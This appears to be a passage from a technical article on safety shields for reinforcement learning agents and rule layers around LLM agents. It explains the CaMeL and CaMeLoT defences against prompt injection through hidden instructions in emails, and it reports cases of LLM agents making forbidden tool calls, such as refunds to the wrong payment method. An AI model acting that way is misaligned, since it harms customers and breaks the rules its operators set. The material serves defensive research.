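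lost return ≤ 2Z / (1 − γ) × (γᵀ + Tη / (κ + Tη))

Here Z is the largest possible reward or penalty per step, η is the largest error in the learned probabilities, and κ is the margin by which the safest policy stays below the risk limit. The proof uses a policy that follows the best safe policy for T steps and then switches to a very safe one. The first term in the brackets accounts for the return lost after the switch. The second accounts for mixing in the very safe policy from the start to compensate for errors in the model. T can be chosen to minimize the total.

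At γ = 0.95 and κ = 0.1, an error of 0.001 in the probabilities gives a bound of 41% of the largest possible difference in return. An error of 0.0001 still gives 9%. The theorem shows that more data will eventually remove the loss, but its bound is too loose to predict how large the loss will be for a particular shield.

The researchers tested the method on six simulated tasks, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action. With few samples, their agents earned clearly less than agents whose shield had the exact probabilities, but with more samples they earned almost as much. In a version of *Pac-Man* with slippery movement, the researchers couldn't build a shield from the smallest samples. Agents whose shield treated the measured frequencies as exact often earned a high reward, but they frequently broke the risk limit at small and moderate sample sizes.

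Each measurement of safety used only 15 episodes. In the ordinary *Pac-Man* task, the limit on failure was 5%, but a policy that failed 10% of the time would have about a one in five chance of completing 15 episodes without a failure. The evidence for safety therefore comes mainly from the theorem. The method also needs a lot of data: 22.5 million transitions in the smallest grid world, which has 225 states and five actions, at 20,000 samples per state-action pair. A simulator can supply these because, unlike a physical robot, it can start from any state, including dangerous ones.

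More data also wouldn't remove every loss, because this implementation, like PROSH, spreads the spare risk evenly over the possible next states. The robot in the lift still couldn't save its whole risk allowance for the more valuable shortcut.

### When the agent cannot see its exact state

A verifier may have an exact model of the environment even when the agent can't tell which state it is in. A partially observable MDP models this case. The agent receives an observation at each step, but several states can produce the same one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) describes a shield that tracks every state the system could be in, given all earlier observations and actions. The shield allows an action only if the agent could still follow the rule from every set of states that might result.

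Suppose the car's distance sensor can be wrong by 1 metre in either direction. At speed 3, a reading of 4 metres could mean the car is 3, 4 or 5 metres away, and from 3 metres it can no longer stop. But if the previous reading was 8 metres, the car was between 7 and 9 metres away. It has since moved 3 metres, so it is now between 4 and 6 metres away. The two readings are both correct to within 1 metre only if the car is 4 or 5 metres away, and it can stop from either distance.

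If the earlier reading had been 7 metres, the shield would have made the car brake then. The true distance could have been 6, 7 or 8 metres, and keeping the speed would have been safe at 7 or 8 but not at 6. When the car is actually 7 or 8 metres away, the imprecise sensor therefore causes over-restriction.

A set of states can be unsafe even if each state in it is safe. A robot may know that it has to turn left or right and that there is a pit directly to one side, but not which side. If it knew, it could turn away from the pit. Because it doesn't, neither turn is certain to be safe, so the shield has to keep the robot from getting into this situation.

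Carr and colleagues rely on an earlier result that the safety of such a set depends only on which states it contains, not on how likely each one is. The verifier therefore needs to know which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. If the rule only forbids certain states, the model may include transitions that never happen, as long as it doesn't omit any that do. If the agent must also reach a goal, the model has to contain every possible transition and no others, since a transition that never happens could be the model's only route to the goal.

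An agent can sometimes remove a restriction by gathering information. In one task, *Evade*, it has to reach an exit before a faster robot catches it, and it can scan the whole grid instead of moving. At one point the shield blocked two directions because the robot might have been there, so the agent scanned and learned where it could safely go. The shield had little effect on the agent's reward in this task. It often blocked nothing, and many of the actions it blocked had a very small chance of causing a collision.

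### The rover that turns back for fuel

In *Refuel*, another of the tasks, a shield can reduce performance. A rover earns a reward of 10 for crossing a six-by-six grid from one corner to the opposite one. Each move uses energy, and the rover can recharge only at certain stations. It has only noisy information about its position and battery. If it might go too far from a station to get back, the shield makes it turn round and recharge, so it may need several attempts to reach the goal.

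Carr and colleagues trained agents with different limits on episode length. In very short episodes, the unshielded agent could do better. It often reached the goal in under 13 steps by risking an empty battery, while the shielded agent ran out of time. This advantage shrank in longer episodes, because the shielded agent could recharge and try again until its moves turned out well.

In a simplified version of the problem, how much the agent loses by following the rule depends on the time available. Suppose every attempt takes 12 steps. A careful attempt succeeds 40% of the time and otherwise brings the rover back to a station. A risky attempt succeeds 70% of the time and otherwise leaves the rover stranded. As in the experiments by Carr and colleagues, there is no discounting. Without the rule, the best plan is to make careful attempts while there is time for another, and a risky one only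 on the last attempt.

| Episode length | Best safe return | Best return of any policy | Price of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 steps | 4.0 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| 24 steps | 6.4 | 8.2 | 1.8 |
| 36 steps | 7.8 | 8.9 | 1.1 |
| 96 steps | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 |

The loss in return from the rule becomes small here because waiting doesn't reduce the return. At γ = 0.95 per step and with unlimited time, the safe plan is worth about 3.2 and an immediate risky attempt about 3.8, so the rule reduces the best return by about 0.6, or 15%, however long the episode lasts. An engineer therefore has to ask how much delay matters to a robot's operator before applying a result like *Refuel* to that robot. The measured loss can be much too large for a patient operator if the experiment had a tight time limit, or too small for an impatient one if it had no discounting.

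If occasional violations are acceptable, the designer can also train the agent with a cautious shield and then remove the shield. Carr and colleagues trained agents with a simple policy-gradient algorithm and removed the shield after 1,000 of 5,000 training episodes. The table gives the number of violations, averaged over all six tasks.

| Training method | Violations during training | Violations after training |
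|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

In the gradual version, the shield acted with a probability that fell slowly from 1 to 0, so the agent received some penalties for unsafe actions while the shield still prevented most of those actions. The agent learned to avoid nearly all violations, but nothing guarantees that it will keep avoiding them.

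### Shields that loosen as knowledge grows

An adaptive shield becomes less restrictive during a run without giving up the proof. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, explain the idea with a train that has to stop before a fixed point on the track. The controller commands an acceleration u, but the train's actual acceleration is θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown constants. If the strongest braking command is −B, the train is certain to brake at a rate of at least

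(lower bound on θ) × B − (upper bound on φ)

and the shield uses this rate to calculate the stopping distance. As the train measures its own acceleration, the two bounds get tighter and the guaranteed rate rises.

Suppose the train approaches at 20 metres per second, B is 1 metre per second squared, and the true values are θ = 1 and φ = 0. At first the shield has only the bounds θ ≥ 0.7 and φ ≤ 0.2. Measurements later tighten these to θ ≥ 0.95 and φ ≤ 0.05. The table ignores the length of the control period.

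| Shield's knowledge | Guaranteed braking rate | Distance needed to stop | Time for the last 400 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bounds | 0.5 m/s² | 400 metres | 40 seconds |
| After measurements | 0.9 m/s² | 222 metres | 31 seconds |
| Exact values | 1.0 m/s² | 200 metres | 30 seconds |

In this example, the first bounds delay the train by ten seconds at every stop, and the measurements remove about nine of those seconds. This would help a suburban train that stops every two minutes a lot, but an express only a little.

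Before the run starts, a person uses a theorem prover to show that the shield is safe for every set of bounds that contains the true values, so the bounds can change during the run without a new proof. The proof must also show that at least one safe action always exists, and that tighter bounds never turn a safe state into an unsafe one. Without that last condition, tightening the bounds on the train's brakes could leave the train in a state from which the shield can't guarantee a stop.

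Measurements are noisy, so each new bound has a small chance of being wrong. The designer limits the total chance of error over the whole run, for example to one in a million, and each update uses up part of that allowance. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second squared, a single measurement needs a margin of about 0.48 to keep the chance of error at one in a million. The average of 100 independent measurements needs only 0.048. Splitting the allowance across ten updates, at one in ten million each, widens each margin by only 9%.

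An agent that earns reward for speed could learn to use only the measurements that make the brakes look good. Feng and colleagues prevent this by having the agent choose which measurements to combine, and how to weight them, without seeing their values. The agent can use each measurement only once.

Under these conditions they prove that the train stays safe for the whole run with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the total allowance. Once the allowance is used up, the bounds stop improving but the shield keeps working. If every episode starts with a new allowance, the risk of failure adds up over the episodes. The proof also depends on the form of the model. If the brakes fade as they heat up, θ is no longer constant, and an old measurement may be too optimistic.

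The method can also handle unknowns that vary from place to place, such as the slope of the track. The designer must supply a limit k on how much the slope's effect can change per metre. A measurement taken 50 metres back then gives a bound that is looser by 50k at the train's current position, so each measurement becomes less useful as the train moves on.

### When the rule changes during the run

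Updates to Feng and colleagues' shield can only add possibilities. A robot exploring an unfamiliar building also discovers obstacles, so its safety rule must forbid states it used to allow. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield designed for this case.

A grid divides the square area that the robot can see into cells. With 400 cells, there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible arrangements of obstacles, far too many to compute a shield for each, so the verifier computes 400 shields in advance, one for an obstacle in each cell. When the robot sees obstacles, it combines the matching shields and keeps only the actions that all of them allow.

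This first step can leave dead ends. Suppose a robot that can't reverse approaches a fork, and each branch contains an obstacle. Each obstacle's shield lets the robot approach because it could take the other branch. At the fork, no action is allowed by both shields. The verifier therefore runs the backward computation again, but only on the actions that the first step left available. Corsi and colleagues prove that every safe controller for the combined rule lies within this smaller set, so the result is no more restrictive than that of a full computation on the same model.

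The robot could still see a new obstacle too late to avoid it, so the shield treats everything outside the visible area as an obstacle. The shield allows an action only if the robot could stay inside the visible area forever afterward. If the new shield has no safe action for the robot's position at the next step, the robot keeps using the old shield until it reaches a position that the new one covers. Corsi and colleagues prove that the robot always has a safe action, as long as the obstacles don't move.

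The researchers tested the method on a simulated vehicle with 70 random navigation problems. The construction guaranteed safety, so they measured computing time. Adapting the shield took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average, and was up to five times faster than computing a new one. But the vehicle's model has a time step of 0.1 seconds, so the vehicle would need ten commands during an adaptation that takes one second. A real vehicle would therefore need faster software or a much slower pace.

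The experiments don't measure how much return the method recovers. Corsi and colleagues report that the vehicle sometimes got stuck, a known problem with shields. Their shield replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, without considering the vehicle's long-run progress.

### Leaving out what safety does not need

A verifier's model can be much smaller than the agent's environment. In the *Pac-Man* task of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, the agent collects coins on a map with 28 free cells while avoiding a ghost. For each position of Pac-Man and the ghost, the remaining coins can be arranged in up to 2²⁸ (about 268 million) ways. The coins affect the reward but not how Pac-Man or the ghost can move, so the verifier's model omits them and has 4,624 states instead of more than a trillion. In one of the media-streaming tasks, leaving out the amount of data in the buffer reduces the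 model from 44,440 states to 2,222.

Omitting features from a shield's model is safe only if they don't affect the danger. If the ghost sped up whenever Pac-Man ate a coin, a shield without coins in its model could let Pac-Man get too close to the ghost.

If a rule allows a small risk, leaving out a feature can also reduce the return. Suppose a shortcut has a 10% risk, the limit is 5%, and a coin appears on the shortcut at random in half of the runs. An agent that took the shortcut only when there was a coin would have a total risk of exactly 5%. A shield whose state leaves out the coin must treat all runs the same way, so it lets the agent take the shortcut with a probability of at most one half, and the agent collects the coin in at most half of the runs that have one. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues exclude such cases from their theorem about return by requiring that the simplified history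 determine the full one. A Pac-Man game where the coins always start in the same places meets this condition, because Pac-Man's past route determines which coins are left.

### Computing in advance or during the run

Even small models can require a lot of computation if the agent can't observe its exact state. The table gives the time Carr and colleagues needed to compute the shields for their six tasks.

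| Task | States | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|
| *Obstacle* | 37 | 2 seconds |
| *Refuel* | 270 | 6 seconds |
| *Rocks* | 331 | 19 seconds |
| *Evade* | 4,232 | 142 seconds |
| *Intercept* | 4,705 | 116 seconds |
| *Avoid* | 5,976 | 167 seconds |

The shield has to work with sets of states, and even 37 states can form about 137 billion sets. Most of these never occur, and the verifier uses a logic solver to avoid listing them one by one. In the worst case, the computing time still grows exponentially with the number of states.

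For continuous systems, the verifier usually has to divide the state space into a grid. A grid cell has much the same effect as an imprecise sensor. If a cell contains all distances from 3 to 5 metres, the shield has to treat a car at 5 metres as if it might be at 3. A finer grid reduces this over-restriction but takes longer to process. In the tests by Corsi and colleagues, the finest grid had about four times as many cells as the coarsest, and preparation took 19 minutes instead of just over three.

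The vehicle has only three state variables, two for its position and one for its direction. A grid with 50 cells per variable has 125,000 cells for three variables and about 15.6 billion for six. This growth is why designers use learned filters or backup policies for robots with many joints.

A proof about equations needs no grid. The train's shield checks only one or two inequalities for each action, whatever the speed and position. But people have to do some of the work that a grid-based verifier does automatically. They have to find a suitable formula for the safe region, and Feng and colleagues note that some of the proofs may need manual help, especially if the model contains unknown functions.

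Online shielding leaves the computation until the agent is running. The verifier examines only the states the agent could reach within a set number of steps, so it can ignore most of a large environment and use the latest information. Corsi and colleagues point out that such shields guarantee safety only up to that horizon. In the car example with a top speed of 4, looking three steps beyond the next state is enough, because an unavoidable crash happens within three steps. At a top speed of 30, the verifier would have to look 29 steps beyond it. With a shorter look-ahead, the verifier could miss an unavoidable crash, as the next-step check does, unless the shield also requires each path to end in a known safe state, as model predictive shielding does.

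Every version of the problem gets harder with several moving agents. The 4,624 states in *Pac-Man* are 68 × 68, which suggests 68 combinations of position and direction for Pac-Man and 68 for the ghost. A second ghost would increase the number of states to about 314,000, and four ghosts would increase it to about 1.45 billion. If a single shield controls several robots, their actions multiply too, so three robots with five actions each have 125 joint actions at every step. Giving each robot its own shield keeps the models small. But unless the robots coordinate, each shield has to account for any move the other robots might make, including moves that their own shields would block.

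## Rule layers around language-model agents

Agents built on large language models (LLMs) take instructions in ordinary language and act through tools, which are programs that search the web, change a booking or run code. They now work in settings that include inboxes, company databases and the people who use them. Nobody can list every state of such a setting, as a verifier can list every position of Pac-Man and a ghost. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, notes that reinforcement learning has become central to the later stages of training LLMs. The conflict between long-run reward and fixed rules therefore arises for these agents too.

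### Which parts of a shield carry over

| Part | Car heading for a wall | Agent serving an airline's customers |
|---|---|---|
| State | Distance and speed | Conversation, past tool calls, contents of the database |
| Action | Change of speed | A tool call, such as cancelling a reservation |
| Forbidden set | Distance of 0 or less | Calls that break a written rule |
| Transition model | Equations of motion | None for customers, websites and other outside systems |
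| Backup policy | Brake to a stop | Refuse the call, ask a person or end the task |

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) defines an LLM agent by its states, actions and observations, a function that turns observations into states, and a policy. The definition lacks the transition function that a verifier uses to reason backwards from an accident. For example, it doesn't limit what responses the agent may receive after sending an email.

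Tool calls are well suited to shielding because a program can read a call's name and arguments before executing it. One rule in τ-bench, a standard set of simulated customer service tasks, allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. A shield can enforce this by looking up the order.

Putting the rule in the agent's instructions is less reliable. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send a refund to PayPal for an order paid by credit card, even though its instructions prohibited this. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), the newer Claude Sonnet 5 made forbidden calls in 13% to 15% of "threat episodes" when it had the policy and in over 98% when it didn't.

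The check is exact only if the tool is narrow. If a tool can run any Python program, a single action can contain thousands of steps, and no checker can predict what every program will do. For a coding agent, Wang and colleagues use rules that check the source code for warning signs, such as a web address outside an approved list. They regard this as an initial safeguard.

A verifier cannot check the rule "cause no harm" without a defined set of forbidden states, and there is no agreed set. An email that reveals a patient's diagnosis has the same form as a harmless one, and people disagree about which outcomes count as harm.

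Refusing a call only partly serves as a backup policy. It usually leaves the database unchanged, much as braking leaves a car at rest. But if an agent has already cancelled a customer's flight and the shield then blocks the new booking, the customer has no ticket. To prevent this, the shield would need a transition model to determine, before the cancellation, whether the agent will be able to complete the booking.

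*Soteria* (2026) reports that translating the policy documents into checkable rules took a few hours for each of three benchmarks, and that an audit found some rules wrongly encoded and others missing.

### Harm from a sequence of allowed steps

Suppose a bank's agent may transfer up to 1,000 euros without approval. A shield that checks each call separately will allow ten transfers of 900 euros to the same account, so 9,000 euros can leave the bank without approval. The shield may also fail to stop the agent from emailing customer records to a stranger if reading records and sending emails are each allowed.

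The next-step check on the car failed because it didn't look far enough ahead, while a check on single calls fails here because it keeps no record of earlier calls. The shield has to keep a running total for the transfers and, for the emails, track where the text came from.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's whole plan against rules of this kind before the plan runs. It extends CaMeL, Google DeepMind's defence against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the agent will read. In CaMeL, one LLM sees only the user's request and writes the plan as a short Python program. Another LLM, which has no tools, extracts data from untrusted text. An instruction hidden in an email can therefore corrupt a value, such as an address, but can't add a step to the plan. CaMeL also records where each value came from and checks this at every tool call.

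CaMeLoT adds four steps before execution:

1. It translates the plan into a finite-state machine with a branch for every possible path through the program.
2. It labels each state with the current tool call, the earlier calls and the origin of each argument.
3. A model checker tests every path against rules in temporal logic.
4. If a path breaks a rule, the LLM receives that path as a counterexample and rewrites the plan.

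One of the test rules concerns an agent that helps a company's security team. The agent may cut a computer off from the network only after human approval. In simplified form, the rule reads

G(isolate the computer → the agent has already called the approval tool)

The formula requires the agent to have requested approval, but it doesn't guarantee that a person agreed unless the tool waits for a positive answer.

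This method doesn't need a model of the outside world. The verifier examines the plan, a short program in a restricted language, and accounts for every branch the program could take. It can reject safe plans because it assumes that a loop may run any number of times, including zero. For example, if a plan requests approval inside a loop over security alerts and isolates the computer afterwards, the verifier finds a path without approval and rejects the plan, even if there is always at least one alert. Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

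The verifier can also check that a required action will happen later in the plan, which is difficult for a shield that checks one action at a time. For example, it can confirm that every path that opens an incident ticket later includes a call to resolve or escalate it. If the plan runs to the end, the agent is guaranteed to make that call, but the call may still fail.

In a test with seven deliberately unsafe plans, CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose rules they expected CaMeL to miss, so the test shows what rules over sequences can express, but not how often agents break such rules.

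With Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attack, CaMeL completed 49 of 97 ordinary tasks and CaMeLoT completed 51. Both systems blocked the same 17 tasks, or 18%. The comparison didn't include an agent without rules, so it doesn't show how many of those 17 tasks the agent would otherwise have completed.

### A solver in front of every call

A customer service agent can't plan every step in advance, because its next step depends on the customer's reply. Agent-C, a system by Kamath and colleagues, therefore checks each tool call as the model generates it. Agent-C keeps a trace of all earlier calls with their inputs and outputs, and can look up facts in the database.

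The designer writes rules with operators such as "before" and "after". For instance, before the agent looks up an order, it must have identified the customer, and the order must belong to that customer. Agent-C adds the proposed call to the trace and uses a logic solver to test whether

(trace including the proposed call) ∧ (rules)

can still be true for some continuation of the run. If so, the agent makes the call. Otherwise, the model has to propose another one. After a set number of failed attempts, it receives an error message instead.

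Kamath and colleagues prove that every Agent-C run that ends normally complies with the rules, assuming that no other process changes the database in the meantime. Agent-C discards any call that the solver can't confirm is compliant, so a solver timeout can reduce performance but not safety.

This test only requires that some continuation comply with the rules, so it is weaker than the game behind a conventional shield, in which the agent must be able to stay safe whatever the environment does. The difference is harmless for "before" rules, because the agent can always comply by making no more calls. For a rule such as "after opening a file, close it", the solver allows the agent to open the file because a closing call could follow. If the model never makes that call, the run ends in a special error state, which the theorem doesn't cover.

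The guarantee also applies only to the rules as encoded. The refund condition printed in the paper accepts any payment method with "gift_card" in its identifier, without checking that the card exists or belongs to the customer. Unless the refund tool checks this, the agent could send money to the wrong card. For rules that require the customer's explicit consent, the researchers added a tool that records it. The LLM apparently calls this tool itself. If so, the solver can prove that the trace contains a confirmation, but not that the customer gave one.

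*MENTOR* (2026) describes a system closer to the original shields. The system tracks the agent's tool calls through a game and computes which calls are unsafe and which make progress, much like the shield of Anand and colleagues. It gives the agent this advice as text or changes the probabilities of the words in its next call. A separate LLM translates the task description and the tools' text outputs into facts for the game, so an error in this translation can lead to a wrong decision.

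### Completed tasks with and without rules

Several studies have measured how many tasks an agent completes with and without enforced rules. One of the earlier examples is AgentSpec, by Wang and colleagues, in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In a simulated household, one rule applies whenever a robot is about to pour a liquid. The robot must stop if the target isn't on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. AgentSpec has no theorem like Agent-C's, and its protection depends on how well its conditions identify danger.

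*Sapien* (2026) describes a system that generates a policy for each task and enforces it with a memory of earlier events. The table compares its results with those of the other two systems.

| Source and model | Tasks | Success without enforced rules | Success with enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamath and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Retail | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Kamath and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Airline | 42.0% | 43.5% |
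| Kamath and colleagues, GPT-5 | Retail | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Kamath and colleagues, GPT-5 | Airline | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Kamath and colleagues, Qwen3-32B | Retail | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Wang and colleagues, household robot | Safe tasks | 58.6% | 54.3% |
| *Sapien*, four models | Tool use | 45 of 80 runs | 43 of 80 runs |

Kamath and colleagues count a task as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke a rule in 7.0% of retail runs. Its total completion rate was between 76.5% and 83.5%, depending on how many of those runs completed the task, compared with 80.5% with Agent-C. For the airline tasks, the range without Agent-C is 42% to 72%. Agent-C clearly increased the number of tasks completed within the rules, but the figures don't show whether the agent completed more or fewer tasks overall.

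Blocking a call can itself improve performance. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports cases in which a forbidden call would have corrupted the database and made the agent's task impossible to complete. Blocking the call kept the task achievable, just as a shield can prevent an untrained robot from crashing and ending the episode.

The household robot's result is easier to interpret. With AgentSpec, the robot carried out no hazardous tasks in any of the ten categories. Without it, the robot carried out 79% of them in the worst category. The completion rate for safe tasks was also 4.4 percentage points lower with AgentSpec. Since these tasks contain no hazards, that drop must come from over-restriction or chance. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested, so the rules may work less well on new hazards. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model caught only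 71% of risky cases.

A difference of two runs out of 80 is too small to show that Sapien reduces performance. When its policies do block a task, it is often because Sapien generates the policy without seeing the environment and makes wrong assumptions about the data or the steps needed. *Permission Denied* (2026) found clearer losses among coding agents, which completed fewer tasks at a higher cost under stricter permissions. The losses were much larger for some models than for others.

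As with physical robots, performance also depends on what happens after the shield blocks an action. With open models, Agent-C can discard just the faulty call and let the model continue from there, but with closed models it has to resend the whole prompt. Kamath and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with the same rules and full compliance in both cases. The model completed 42.1% of retail tasks when Agent-C discarded just the faulty call and 36.5% when it resent the whole prompt.

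Checking a call can be very fast. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) measured a median check time of 0.19 milliseconds on the server with 32 agents running at once, and average running time changed by less than 7%. It also reports that enforcement preserved task success when agents tried to break a rule. Agent-C, however, raised the average running time with Qwen3-32B from 333 seconds to 480.

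*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses the language of shielding for a system with a much weaker guarantee. An LLM extracts rules in temporal logic from policy documents, and the system learns how much weight to give each rule. It judged about 91% of test cases correctly and wrongly flagged about 5% of safe ones.

Chen and colleagues report the share of an agent's successful tasks that followed the policy. With ShieldAgent, this share rose from 22.8% to 50.7% on GitLab, a site for software projects. The figure doesn't show how ShieldAgent affects the number of completed tasks, because blocking violations raises the share even if the agent completes no more tasks within the rules. For example, if an agent completes 50 tasks, 11 of them within the rules, and ShieldAgent blocks 28 of the other 39, the share rises from 22% to 50%.

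AgentSpec, ShieldAgent, Agent-C and CaMeLoT all add rules to agents that were trained without them. In Brorholt and colleagues' cruise-control experiment, training with the shield improved performance far more than choosing better replacement actions did. LLM agents might also benefit from training with their rules in place, but the tests of these four systems didn't measure this.

### Guarantees from a model of the world

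Rules on tool calls can't cover harm through other people's reactions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more ambitious approach that combines a mathematical model of how an AI system affects the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the model. With such a model, a verifier could work backwards from a harmful outcome, as it does for the car, and find the earlier action that the agent must avoid.

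The main objection is that building the model is the hardest part. Delgrange supports the general approach but concedes that current methods need an accurate model of everything relevant to safety, fully known dynamics, or a small domain. He writes that "such assumptions collapse" in open-ended settings, where guarantees matter most.

People are especially hard to model. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues could sample the same situation many times in a simulator, but an agent can't email a customer the same message thousands of times and treat the replies as independent samples, because the customer remembers the earlier messages. If a designer allowed for every possible reply instead of estimating probabilities, the shield would block nearly everything, because almost any message could lead to harm.

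Delgrange replies that agents should learn the model and continually measure how reliable it is. In his example, a delivery robot trained in a warehouse's main corridor discovers a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has never seen the forklifts there. The verifier should mark the route as uncertified because the model has too little data about it. In an unfamiliar situation, an LLM would write a small model of the environment as a program, and a model checker would test that program against the specification. The LLM would then revise the program using any counterexample and new observations.

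He also points to safe policy improvement, in which the agent keeps every model consistent with its data and accepts a new policy only if it is an improvement under all of them. This resembles a shield that allows for a range of probabilities. The established versions need a lot of data and don't scale to general environments.

This reply answers only part of the objection. A model checker can prove that a program violates the specification, but it can't detect that the program leaves out the forklifts. Only observation can reveal that, and the robot may be unable to observe the shortcut while it has to stay out of it. Delgrange acknowledges that the generated programs may be inconsistent, that verification may be slow, and that errors may grow as the model or the specification drifts. His paper sets out a research agenda and contains no experiments.

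Designers can already obtain guarantees for the parts of the environment they control. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides ready-made models for a family of small grid worlds. CaMeLoT's verifier works with a model of the plan, and Agent-C reads the actual order database. If the rule is written correctly, Agent-C can guarantee that a refund goes to the card that paid for the order, but not that the customer is honest about the reason for the refund.
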